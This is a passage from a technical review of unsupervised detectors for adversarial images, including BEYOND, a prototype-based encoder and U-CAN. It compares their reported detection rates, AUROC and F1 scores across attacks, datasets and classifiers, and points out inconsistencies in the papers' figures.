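He and colleagues examined the second assumption with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at a budget of 8/255. They derived a condition under which an alteration should move the encoder's label back towards the correct one, and measured how often each alteration met it. Rotation met the condition for 99.9% of the images, colour changes for 99.0%, cropping and grayscale for only about 41% each, and horizontal flips for 25.9%. The low figure for flips is not surprising, because a flip moves the attacker's changes without making any of them smaller. A combination of cropping, resizing, flipping and colour changes, like the one used to train the encoder, met the condition for 99.7%.

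These percentages are more useful as a ranking than as a guarantee. The condition uses the budget as a limit on the total length of the change, but a budget of 8/255 normally limits the change to each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the total length can be up to 55 times the budget.

The detection results match the ranking. Copies made with colour changes, resizing and rotation gave an average AUROC of 97.09 over four attacks, compared with 92.59 for copies made with grayscale, cropping and flips in both directions. Even the weaker set separates most attacked images from clean ones. The label test may explain part of the weaker set's performance, since it can work without any change in the embeddings.

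Stronger alterations can make detection worse because they can also move the embeddings of clean images. In tests by He and colleagues, the average AUROC was 99.13 with BEYOND's usual alterations, about 95 with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and just under 90 with Mixup, which blends two whole images. The usual alterations come from SimSiam's training, so choosing them required no attacked images. A developer who chose alterations by testing them on PGD examples would be tuning the detector on attacks.

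### Results against attackers unaware of the detector

In the main tests, the attacker knows everything about the classifier but does not know that the detector exists. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. All attacks have a budget of 8/255. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate, with the rate at 3% in brackets.

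| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.16% (76.37%) | 89.80% (81.93%) | 61.05% (51.74%) |
| PGD | 82.80% (69.50%) | 85.90% (76.00%) | 89.80% (82.20%) |
| C&W | 91.48% (85.29%) | 91.96% (84.32%) | 76.69% (68.50%) |
| AutoAttack | 93.42% (88.33%) | 90.90% (83.91%) | 84.25% (72.06%) |

On CIFAR-10, BEYOND catches more AutoAttack images than PGD images, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack on a classifier. The results for AutoAttack's four parts help explain this. The self-adjusting version of PGD that uses the usual loss is about as hard to detect as ordinary PGD (AUROC 96.60 versus 96.48), but the other three parts are easier to detect (98.60 or higher). So an attack's success against the classifier is a poor guide to how hard the attack is to detect.

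BEYOND's weakest result is against FGSM on ImageNet, where it misses 39 of every 100 attacked images. FGSM was the easiest of three ImageNet attacks for CADet to detect, but it had a larger budget in that test, about 13/255. BEYOND reached an AUROC of 97.59 against FGSM with the larger budget and a different classifier, so the budget may explain some of the difference.

In the comparison with other detectors, which also covers unseen attacks, BEYOND has an AUROC of about 99 on CIFAR-10. The comparison used a different classifier and a smaller PGD budget, about 5/255, than the test in which BEYOND caught 82.80% of PGD images. The two results cannot come from the same test, because a detector that catches 82.80% at a 5% false-positive rate can have an AUROC of at most 99.14, and the comparison reports 99.28 for PGD.

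The norm used to limit an attack's changes makes little difference to how well BEYOND detects it. He and colleagues ran AutoAttack with limits on L∞, L2 or L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). AUROC stayed between 99.07 and 99.18 on CIFAR-10 and between 97.14 and 97.26 on ImageNet.

In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) independently tested BEYOND on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again with attackers unaware of the detector. They compared it with their own method, a network that learns to turn attacked images back into clean ones and flags an input if the first correction is large. Their method detected PGD almost perfectly, better than BEYOND, but it had trained on examples of PGD. BEYOND was generally better against C&W, except at very low false-positive rates on CIFAR-100, even though their method had trained on that attack too. Collaert and colleagues call these detection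 results preliminary.

They also found that BEYOND's detection of PGD levelled off or fell slightly as the budget grew. The first-order argument predicts the opposite, because doubling δ doubles both ε and m, and so doubles the gap between their lengths. A linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, so the argument may fail at larger budgets. Larger changes may also survive augmentation well enough to give the copies the attacker's label, which would weaken the label test.

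He and colleagues also added BEYOND to the four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, which raised their robust accuracy under AutoAttack from between 62% and 66% to between 81% and 84%. For the classifier with the highest score, the share of images that were neither classified correctly nor flagged fell from 33.8% to 15.6%, so BEYOND caught a little over half of the errors. That is well below the 93.42% it caught with an ordinary classifier. Part of the reason is that the adversarially trained classifier gets 7.8% of images wrong without any attack, and those errors may leave nothing unusual for the detector to find. The changes needed to fool an adversarially trained classifier may also affect other networks more, including the encoder.

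### When the classifier and the encoder disagree

The label test assumes that the classifier and the encoder's classification head normally give a clean image the same label, but their accuracies on clean images show that they often don't. If the classifier is correct on 80.86% of these images and the encoder on 68.30%, the classifier must be right and the encoder wrong on at least 12.56% of them.

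| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Encoder accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53% | 90.74% | 0.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.34% | 66.04% | 9.30% |
| ImageNet | 80.86% | 68.30% | 12.56% |

The true disagreement is larger than this minimum unless the encoder is right only on images the classifier also gets right, and both give the same wrong label whenever both are wrong. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even the minimum exceeds the 5% of clean images that the detector is allowed to flag.

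Suppose the classifier correctly labels a clean photograph of a panda, but the encoder labels it "bear". If all 50 copies also come out as "bear", the label count is zero, just as it would be for a successful attack that left the encoder unaffected. To keep false positives at 5%, the developer has to lower the label threshold until most such images pass, which also lets some attacked images through. If more than 5% of clean images had a label count of zero, the label test could not meet that limit, because even a threshold of one matching copy would flag too many of them.

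This probably makes ImageNet harder for BEYOND, but it cannot explain all the results. The detector catches more PGD images on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It also does about as well on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, despite a much larger gap in accuracy.

An operator would want to check some of the flagged clean images anyway, because the classifier mislabels them. For the four adversarially trained classifiers, He and colleagues report a combined accuracy that counts a clean image as a success if the classifier is right and the detector accepts the image, or if the classifier is wrong and the detector rejects it. Adding BEYOND raised this figure for all four, in one case from 88.74% to 90.81%. The figure can rise only if the detector rejects more misclassified images than correctly classified ones, so more than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images it flagged were misclassified.

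### Removing a test, using fewer copies and changing the encoder

He et al. compared the full detector with versions that use only one test. The label test was better at small budgets and the embedding test at large ones, but the combination was best overall. They ran this comparison against attackers who knew about the detector, so it does not measure how much each test contributes to the results against unaware attackers.

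They also varied the number of copies from 5 to 80. Detection of PGD generally improved up to 50 copies and then levelled off.

Changing the encoder had a larger effect. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over seven attacks was 99.0 with MoCo v3, 98.0 with SimSiam, 97.6 with BYOL, 97.2 with SwAV and 94.3 with DeepCluster v2. MoCo v3, which trains with negatives as SimCLR does, was the best encoder against every attack on both CIFAR datasets. BYOL, which has no negatives, gives results close to SimSiam's. SwAV and DeepCluster v2 train an encoder to match images with cluster centres rather than directly with their own copies, which He and colleagues give as the reason for their lower scores. They chose SimSiam for the main experiments because its trained weights were easier to obtain, so a user with a MoCo v3 encoder could expect somewhat better results on similar images.

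All five encoders are self-supervised. The comparison therefore cannot show whether BEYOND needs self-supervised training as much as CADet does.

### Running cost

BEYOND adds an encoder and heads with 20.62 million parameters to the classifier, and He and colleagues measured its running time at 1.12 seconds. The latent neighborhood graph, an earlier detector that compares each input with stored clean and attacked examples, has 8.33 million parameters but took 9.22 seconds. Three of the four adversarially trained classifiers have 254 million parameters and took 1.21 seconds.

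He and colleagues report 0.715 billion operations for BEYOND and 38.8 billion for each of those three classifiers. A ResNet-18 needs roughly half a billion operations to process a single CIFAR image, so the figure for BEYOND appears to cover only one pass through the encoder. Processing the original and all 50 copies would take about 36 billion, nearly as much as one of the large classifiers. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation proportionally but make detection somewhat less accurate.

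The relative overhead also depends on the classifier. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, calculated that BEYOND's additional model had 11.91 times as many parameters as the small ResNet-110 it protected. They also point out that the method needs a good self-supervised encoder for the kind of images being checked. Developers can download one for everyday photographs, but may have to train one for specialised images such as medical scans.

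## Li, Angelov and Suri: clusters and prototypes learned from clean images

In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), Li, Angelov and Suri (2024) train an encoder to group clean images into clusters without class labels. They expect attacked images to fit these clusters less well. CADet and BEYOND make 50 altered copies of every image they check, but this method uses altered copies only in training, so the finished encoder processes each image once. The reported results are good but hard to interpret, because the published descriptions don't explain how the method uses the encoder's output to decide whether an image was attacked.

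### Three losses

Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first, which Li and colleagues call pixel mapping, is an InfoNCE loss with temperature 0.1 and batches of 256 images, which give each positive pair 255 negatives. SimCLR draws its augmentations at random, but Li and colleagues search for the two augmentations that make the loss largest. In the earlier example at this temperature, the method would choose the positive pair with similarity 0.3 over the one with similarity 0.9, whose loss was already close to zero. The search could also pick two crops with no content in common, and Li and colleagues do not list which alterations they allow.

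The second loss pulls each image towards a prototype, a representative training image from a crowded part of the embedding space. In simplified form, for an image with embedding v,

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \frac{\exp(v\cdot p^+/\gamma)}{\sum_{p^-}\exp(v\cdot p^-/\gamma)}$$

where p⁺ is the prototype of the image's own cluster and the p⁻ are other prototypes. The first loss treats two photographs of pandas as unrelated. The second pulls them towards the same prototype if they belong to the same cluster. ArcFace does something similar with class centres, but it needs class labels.

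The scale γ is the average distance of a cluster's images from their prototype, divided by log(n + 10), where n is the number of images. For a cluster of 100 images, γ is about 0.17 if the average distance is 0.8 and about 0.085 if it is 0.4. If an image is more similar to its own prototype than to another by 0.3, dividing by γ turns that difference into about 1.8 in the loose cluster and 3.5 in the tight one. Images in the loose cluster therefore have to move closer to their prototype to reach an equally low loss, which keeps the clusters about equally compact.

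With only these two losses, images in the same cluster can end up with embeddings that are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on prototypes neglect such differences between individual images, so a model trained on some pictures of tanks may struggle with an unfamiliar tank. They therefore add a "discrimination bank", which stores up to 10 image embeddings for each prototype, and a third loss:

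$$\mathcal{L}_3 = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v,z)\cos(v,p)/\varphi)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v,z_j)\cos(v,p_j)/\varphi)}$$

Here z is the stored embedding of the same image, p is its prototype, and z_j and p_j are the stored embeddings and prototypes in the comparison. The scale φ works like γ. (The printed formula has no −log. Minimising it in that form would push an image away from its own stored embedding, so the logarithm is probably missing by mistake.)

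If an image has a similarity of 0.8 to its prototype, 0.9 to its own stored embedding and 0.6 to another image's stored embedding in the same cluster, the two products are 0.72 and 0.48. Both include the factor 0.8, so training can widen the gap only by making the image more similar to its own stored embedding or less similar to the other one.

Training uses only the first loss for the first 20 of 200 passes through the data, then gives all three losses equal weight. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy when they gave the second and third losses up to ten times the weight of the first.

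### The encoder

The encoder is a ResNet-50 in which attention layers replace some of the convolutions. An attention layer updates each position in a grid of image features with information from other positions. On a 56 by 56 grid, a layer that compares all 3,136 positions with one another makes about 9.8 million comparisons. Axial attention compares each position only with those in its own row and column, so it makes about 350,000.

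The original axial attention processes the two directions one after the other. Li and colleagues process them in parallel, as an earlier network for medical images did, which allows training on two graphics processors at once. The parallel version raised detection accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across three network designs, compared with 2.1 for ordinary axial attention. They call the network PAA-ResNet, for parallel axial attention, and built three sizes. The largest, PAA-ResNet-L, has 45.9 million parameters and a reported running time of 10.1 milliseconds.

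### From an embedding to a verdict

The trained encoder turns an image into 128 numbers. The ECCV paper gives no suspicion score based on those numbers and no threshold. The paper's conference page doesn't link to a supplement. The conference poster describes the three losses but doesn't give a decision rule. The later workshop paper, *Robust Self-Supervised Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024), doesn't give one either.

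Li and colleagues argue that an attack moves an image away from the prototypes of its correct class but leaves it clearly different from those of the wrong class. A detector could therefore measure the distance to the nearest prototype. Sim-DNN, an earlier detector from the same university (Soares, Angelov and Suri, 2022, *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*), flags an image if the image's similarity to the nearest prototype is more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the running average. With an average of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a limit of three deviations, it would flag any image with a similarity below 0.65.

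The newer method cannot use this rule as described, because Li and colleagues discard the bank, including its stored prototypes, after training. A developer could compute new prototypes from clean images but would have to choose the distance measure and the threshold without guidance from the paper.

Li and colleagues compare their encoder with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that doesn't classify images as clean or attacked, so they must have added a step to have it detect attacks. Another possibility is that this step was a small classifier trained on the embeddings of clean and attacked images. For their transfer tests, they fine-tuned DINOv2 and three similar encoders on the same training data as the supervised detectors, which normally learn from labelled clean and attacked images.

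Li and colleagues state that their method needs only unlabelled clean images for training. This is consistent with its three losses, none of which uses an attacked image. But if PAA-ResNet also had a final classifier trained on attacks, the complete detector would depend on attack data.

### Tests on three datasets

Li and colleagues trained the encoder on 50,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images and used another 10,000 for validation. They tested it on 10,000 images from each of three other datasets: ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects; CIFAR-10; and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They applied seven attacks to every test image, which gave 70,000 attacked images per dataset.

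The attacks include FGSM, PGD and C&W. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in smaller steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. JSMA concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels, and SSAH hides its changes in an image's fine detail.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budgets are about 2/255 for FGSM, 2.6/255 for PGD and 7.7/255 for BIM. PGD's step size is twice its budget, so nearly every step leaves each pixel value at the upper or lower limit the budget allows. This prevents the small adjustments that normally make PGD more precise than FGSM.

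The paper does not name the classifier that the attacks targeted, so we cannot tell whether the attacks had to transfer from another network to the encoder, as in the main tests of CADet and BEYOND. It is also unclear how many of the attacked images fooled the classifier. The averages cover all 70,000 attacked images, apparently including any that did not.

Li and colleagues report a "detection rate" for clean and attacked images but do not define it in the ECCV paper. It most naturally means the share of each group that receives the correct verdict. Soares and colleagues, from the same laboratory, use the term more loosely. They define it as the share of all verdicts that are correct, but also report it for classifiers with no detector, where it means classification accuracy. The table assumes the per-group meaning and gives the percentage for clean images first, then attacked images.

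| Method | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA-ResNet-L | 93.8 / 86.8 | 94.8 / 89.0 | 91.7 / 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 92.5 / 82.8 | 94.3 / 86.7 | 91.7 / 83.9 |
| DTBA (supervised) | 84.2 / 62.3 | 87.0 / 74.1 | 85.3 / 68.8 |
| Sim-DNN | 79.2 / 60.3 | 82.0 / 65.7 | 80.6 / 62.2 |

On ImageNet-R, PAA-ResNet-L wrongly flags 6.2% of clean images. Its detection rate for attacked images is 4.0 percentage points higher than that of DINOv2 and about 14 points higher than that of SimCat, the better of two earlier unsupervised detectors in the comparison. The lead over DINOv2 is smaller on the other datasets, and the two perform equally on clean COCO images.

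DINOv2 was not designed to detect attacks, yet it comes within a few points of PAA-ResNet-L. It does have about a billion parameters, far more than PAA-ResNet-L, but its results still make it harder to attribute PAA-ResNet-L's performance to the new losses alone. The undescribed decision step may account for much of the performance.

### What each loss contributes

Li and colleagues also trained PAA-ResNet-L with different combinations of losses and tested each version on ImageNet-R.

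| Training loss | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 60.1% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary InfoNCE | 72.0% | 63.5% |
| Hard pairs | 76.7% | 68.9% |
| Prototypes | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| Hard pairs and prototypes | 90.4% | 82.8% |
| Prototypes and bank | 89.5% | 82.0% |
| All three | 93.8% | 86.8% |

Adding prototypes to hard pairs raises the results by almost 14 points on both clean and attacked images. Adding the bank then raises them by another 3.4 points on clean images and 4.0 on attacked ones (the paper's text gives the second gain as 4.4). Adding hard pairs to the other two losses gives slightly larger gains than adding the bank last, at 4.3 points on clean images and 4.8 on attacked ones.

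The benefit of searching for hard pairs is less certain. Pixel mapping beats ordinary InfoNCE by about 5 points, but the two may differ in other ways besides the choice of pairs. Another version, described only as using SimCLR's data augmentation, scored 65.6% on clean images and 50.1% on attacked ones. If this was the same loss with randomly chosen augmentations, the search would account for gains of 11 points on clean images and 19 on attacked ones.

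The two percentages generally rise together, so the improvements do not come from just moving the threshold, which would raise one and lower the other.

### Moving to unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another to see how well they transfer. They emphasise that all detectors do worse on unfamiliar datasets and that theirs declines less than the supervised ones. Their comparisons keep the training dataset fixed and change the test images, so a drop could just mean that the new test images are harder. Their results also allow a cleaner comparison, which keeps the test dataset fixed and changes only the training data. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each method classed correctly. ILSVRC is the version of ImageNet used in a long-running recognition competition.

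| Test dataset | Training dataset | PAA-ResNet-L | DINOv2 | DTBA | Sim-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R | 87.9 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 87.6 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ILSVRC | 87.0 | 82.6 | 78.2 | 71.2 |

Training on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet-R lowers PAA-ResNet-L's score on ImageNet-R by 4.5 points and DTBA's by 15.3. Training on ILSVRC instead of CIFAR-100 lowers their scores on CIFAR-100 by 0.6 and 4.9 points. DTBA is much closer to PAA-ResNet-L when the training and test images come from the same dataset, and on ILSVRC the two are almost equal (90.3% and 90.5%). Most of the new method's advantage over DTBA therefore appears when the test images come from a different dataset. DINOv2 also transfers well, losing 5.1 and 1.4 points, so this advantage may come from self-supervised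 training in general rather than from prototypes or the bank.

These tests change the images but use the same seven attacks throughout, so they measure how well a detector handles a new kind of image, not a new attack family.

### What an average over seven attacks hides

All the results for PAA-ResNet are averages over the seven attacks. An average of 86.8% could mean that the detector catches about 87% of the examples from every attack, or that it catches 98% from six attacks and only 20% from the seventh. An attacker who knew this would use the seventh attack every time, so the lowest figure can matter more than the average.

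Results for other detectors suggest that such gaps can be large. *Adversarial Attack Detection via Fuzzy Predictions* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024) introduces a different detector, trained on attacked images, and reports results separately for each of the same seven attacks, with matching settings. The table gives the paper's ImageNet-R detection rates for two older methods included for comparison, Sim-DNN and HM. HM measures how central an image's features are among those of other images.

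| Attack | Sim-DNN | HM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.0% | 87.3% |
| PGD | 66.2% | 85.2% |
| SSAH | 61.4% | 80.7% |
| DeepFool | 28.3% | 85.2% |
| BIM | 26.0% | 79.3% |
| C&W | 26.1% | 81.1% |
| JSMA | 34.6% | 88.4% |
| Average | 44.8% | 83.9% |

HM performs fairly evenly across the attacks. Sim-DNN averages 44.8%, but it catches more than 60% of the adversarial examples from three attacks and less than 35% from each of the other four. PAA-ResNet's performance could be even like HM's or uneven like Sim-DNN's.

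Sim-DNN's average also differs between the two papers. In the ECCV paper it is 60.3% on ImageNet-R, more than 15 points higher than in the other paper, and 77.4% when the training images also come from ImageNet-R. Different training data may explain part of this variation, but it is several times larger than PAA-ResNet-L's lead over DINOv2.

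## U-CAN: contrastive layers added to the classifier under attack

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed U-CAN (Unsupervised adversarial detection via Contrastive Auxiliary Networks) in 2025. It adds small networks to the classifier itself, whereas CADet, BEYOND and the prototype method of Li, Angelov and Suri all train or reuse a separate encoder. Each added network turns the output of an intermediate layer into an embedding. An existing detector then uses these embeddings to decide whether to flag the image.

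An attack on the classifier has to pass through the layers that U-CAN uses, so it can leave a trace there without transferring to another network. But by the last layers, a successful attack may have made the image look like a normal member of the wrong class, and a detector that used only one late layer would then find nothing unusual. The detectors that Mizrahi and colleagues combine with U-CAN therefore use several layers at once.

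### Small networks on a frozen classifier

The classifier's weights stay fixed, so adding U-CAN does not change any of its predictions. Each auxiliary block works as follows.

1. Take the output of one intermediate layer. In a convolutional network, this is a grid with many values at each position.
2. Replace the values at each position with a fixed number of weighted sums of them. The weights are the same at every position, and training sets them.
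3. Average over all positions to get a single vector.
4. Scale the vector to length 1 and compare its direction with a learned centre for each class.

For a 224 × 224 image, an early block of a ResNet-50 outputs 56 × 56 × 256 values, or about 800,000. U-CAN reduces these to an embedding of 512 numbers. The embedding has 256 numbers for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 768 for the vision transformer (ViT).

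Mizrahi and colleagues attached 16 blocks to the ResNet-50, 13 to VGG-16 and 12 to the ViT. They trained each classifier's blocks together on clean images, minimising the average of the blocks' losses. The loss requires a class label for every training image, so U-CAN is attack-free but not self-supervised. Mizrahi and colleagues mention that a "pseudo-identity" could replace the class label, but all three of their test datasets are labelled.

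### What the angular margin does

Each block has its own ArcFace loss, which adds a margin m to the angle between an embedding and its correct class centre, and multiplies all the cosines by a scale s. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) sets s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, about 28.6 degrees. Mizrahi and colleagues say they kept the default settings, which are presumably these.

Suppose a panda's embedding is 35 degrees from the panda centre and 60 degrees from the bear centre, and there are no other classes. The table shows the loss with and without the margin.

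| | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Angle used for "panda" | 35° | 63.6° |
| Cosine for "panda" | 0.819 | 0.444 |
| Cosine for "bear" | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Difference × 64 | 20.4 | −3.6 |
| Probability of "panda" | almost 100% | 2.7% |
| Loss | almost 0 | 3.6 |

Without the margin, there is nothing left for training to correct. The margin makes the loss treat the panda as a misclassified image until its embedding is less than 31.4 degrees from the "panda" centre. Deng and colleagues found that the angle to the correct centre typically fell from around 90 degrees to around 30 during training.

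The scale s has to be inside the exponentials to have any effect. In the loss that Mizrahi and colleagues print, s multiplies each exponential from outside, so it cancels out. With ten evenly spread classes, the loss would then be about 1.5 even for an image exactly at its class centre. The outside placement is probably a misprint, because the paper's earlier formula for the class probability has s inside the exponent.

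ArcFace applies its margin by adding a constant to the angle, which keeps the margin the same size everywhere on the sphere. SphereFace instead multiplies the angle by a constant, and CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine. Deng and colleagues tried ArcFace margins from 0.4 to 0.55 on three face-recognition tests. A margin of 0.5 had the best or joint-best result on each, although the differences were small.

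Detection should benefit from the emptier space between classes. An attacked panda image that has moved some way towards "bus" can still be among the clean pandas if they are spread widely around their centre, but it will stand out if they are packed closely together. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the margin makes the embeddings more sensitive to small changes in the image. They illustrate this with two-dimensional plots of the layers, but each plot shows just one adversarial example, so the detection results are much better evidence.

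### Choosing layers from clean images

Early layers often respond to edges and textures, which do not separate classes well. Mizrahi and colleagues compute a separation score for each block on clean validation images to decide which blocks to use. The score is half the difference between an image's cosine similarity to its own class centre and its average similarity to the other centres. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.4.

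They then keep every block from a chosen depth onwards. For the ViT, they start at block 5 on CIFAR-10, block 6 on a dataset of mammal photographs and block 3 on a small part of ImageNet. They give no exact cut-off for the score, but choosing the layers this way requires no attacked images.

### Comparing neighbours at every layer

Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), is one of the two detectors that Mizrahi and colleagues combine with U-CAN. At each layer, DkNN finds the training images whose representations are closest to the input's and counts how many have a different label from the predicted one. A high count means the training data give the prediction little support.

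Suppose a detector uses ten layers and finds ten neighbours at each, 100 in all. A clean image of a panda might have five neighbours that are not pandas. If an attack makes the classifier label the panda a "bus", the neighbours in the early layers may still be pandas, and only those in the late layers buses. The detector counts the neighbours that are not buses, say 45, and compares that number with the counts for a calibration set of clean images. If only 4 of 1,000 clean images have a count of 45 or more, the prediction has a credibility of 0.4%.

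Papernot and McDaniel argue that an image's representation starts out in the correct class, so when the network gets the label wrong, some layer must have moved it. DkNN checks for signs of that move, but it also gives low credibility to unusual images that nobody has attacked. Its credibility was below 10% on rotated and other transformed images and on images from unfamiliar classes, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. This helps spot unreliable predictions but can cause false alarms in a detector meant only for attacks.

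With U-CAN, DkNN searches for neighbours among the new embeddings instead of the classifier's original features. Clean images of the same class should be closer together there, so fewer of their neighbours should have the wrong label. This would make an attacked image with many wrongly labelled neighbours easier to detect.

### Rejecting images that no class fits

Deep neural rejection (DNR), from *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019), trains an extra classifier, a support vector machine, on each of several layers. Each machine scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples of each class. In DNR, this similarity falls towards zero with distance, so an input far from all the examples gets a low score for every class.

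Another support vector machine combines the scores from the layers. If an image looks like a panda at one layer and a bus at another, neither class should get a high combined score, so DNR should reject the image. Mizrahi and colleagues expected DNR to work better with U-CAN's tighter clusters, so they also tested the two together.

### Feature squeezing as a baseline

The third detector in their comparison, *Feature Squeezing* (2017), uses the classifier's predictions rather than its intermediate layers. It assumes that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to hide their changes. The detector removes some of that detail and checks whether the prediction changes.

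Reducing the colour depth to 4 bits, for example, cuts the 256 levels per colour in an ordinary image to 16, spaced 17 steps apart. If an attack changes a value by 8 steps, rounding removes the change a little more than half the time. Otherwise, the value rounds to the next level and the change grows to 17 steps. Rounding removes a change of 16 steps only about 6% of the time. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, different attacks require different simplifications, so it helps to combine several.

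The suspicion score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Suppose the probabilities of "panda", "bus" and everything else for a clean panda image go from 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04 to 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06. The score is 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06. If the probabilities for an attacked panda image go from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the score is 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 1.40. The maximum possible score is 2.

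Early results were good. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported 98.8% accuracy against C&W on handwritten digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. The attackers in the early tests did not know about the defence.

### Results at a budget of 16/255

Mizrahi and colleagues tested the detectors with three classifiers on three datasets: CIFAR-10, the mammal photographs and the ImageNet subset. The table gives F1 averaged over these nine combinations. The budget is 16/255, twice the usual 8/255.

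| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-CAN with DNR | 84.6 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| U-CAN with DkNN | 83.0 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| DkNN | 77.8 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| DNR | 69.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Feature squeezing | 85.8 | 85.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |

(Two of the AutoAttack averages differ from the printed ones, which do not match the nine scores behind them. The paper gives 86.0 for U-CAN with DNR and 62.5 for feature squeezing.)

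Comparing DkNN with and without U-CAN is the most informative comparison because only the features change. U-CAN raises the average by about 5 points for every attack. It improves 30 of the 36 individual scores, and four of the six that fall are for VGG-16 against C&W or AutoAttack. The new embeddings therefore seem to help DkNN, although not equally with every classifier.

At a budget of 8/255, the averages for both versions of U-CAN against C&W and AutoAttack are within about a point of those in the table. The FGSM results at that budget are less reliable. In seven of nine cases, U-CAN with DkNN and U-CAN with DNR have the same score to one decimal place. Two different detectors are unlikely to agree so often, so the paper may contain a copying error.

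The C&W results also give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. In its standard form, C&W has no fixed budget, so the tests labelled 16/255 and 8/255 may be almost the same test run twice. The scores of U-CAN with DkNN differ between the two by up to 5.3 points for a single classifier and dataset, so a lead of two or three points in one such test is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

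### What flagging every image would score

A detector that flags every image in a balanced test gets an F1 of 66.7. Mizrahi and colleagues made their adversarial examples from the clean test images, so their tests were probably balanced or nearly balanced.

At 16/255, 19 of DNR's 36 scores are within one point of 66.7. Its averages of 69 to 79 therefore combine many tests in which it detected practically nothing with a few in which it was nearly perfect. With the ViT, its average over all datasets and attacks is 66.9.

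Feature squeezing's low scores have a different problem. Against C&W, its F1 with VGG-16 is 11.2 on the mammal photographs and 2.7 on the ImageNet subset. A threshold low enough to flag every input would have scored far higher, so Mizrahi and colleagues must have left it out of their search for the best threshold, at least for feature squeezing.

Replacing every score below 66.7 with 66.7 raises feature squeezing's average from 64.8 to 78.1 against C&W and from 66.7 to 77.3 against AutoAttack. U-CAN with DkNN is still ahead, but its lead against C&W shrinks from 21 points to less than 8. The adjustment only removes a penalty that the method of choosing thresholds should have prevented. It does not make feature squeezing a better detector, since flagging everything is useless in practice.

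### Where the older detectors win

The averages also hide large differences between classifiers. The next table averages F1 over all datasets and attacks at 16/255.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-CAN with DNR | 88.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 |
| U-CAN with DkNN | 85.7 | 82.0 | 91.3 |
| DkNN | 77.9 | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| DNR | 84.4 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 78.7 | 55.7 | 93.0 |

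With the ViT, feature squeezing does better than U-CAN with DkNN and almost as well as U-CAN with DNR. On the ImageNet subset, it beats both against all four attacks. Over all 36 tests, it has a higher F1 than U-CAN with DkNN in 19, including eight of the nine FGSM tests. U-CAN has the higher average because it avoids very poor results. A developer protecting a ViT would have good reason to try feature squeezing first, since it requires no training.

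Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that feature squeezing does well against FGSM because it neutralises that attack's relatively small changes. This is hard to accept, because FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, so no other attack under the same limit can make larger changes. Perhaps a one-step attack leaves the classifier less sure of the wrong label, so a little smoothing is enough to change the prediction.

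Plain DNR outperforms U-CAN by a wide margin in some tests. With the ResNet-50 on the ImageNet subset, it scores 99.4 against AutoAttack, compared with 87.9 for U-CAN with DkNN and 91.5 for U-CAN with DNR. With VGG-16 on the same images, the scores are 98.6, 88.2 and 80.0, in the same order.

Plain DNR scores above 97 in nine of the 36 tests, and adding U-CAN lowers its score in all nine, by between 1.4 and 18.6 points. U-CAN still raises DNR's average because it helps so much in the tests where DNR alone detects almost nothing. It may do harm elsewhere because reducing each layer to a few hundred numbers discards information that DNR had been using. DNR's settings may also have been poorly suited to some of the classifiers. On the ImageNet subset, the same detector with the same ResNet-50 scores 99.4 against PGD and 66.7 against FGSM, an unusually large difference.

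### A separate threshold for every attack

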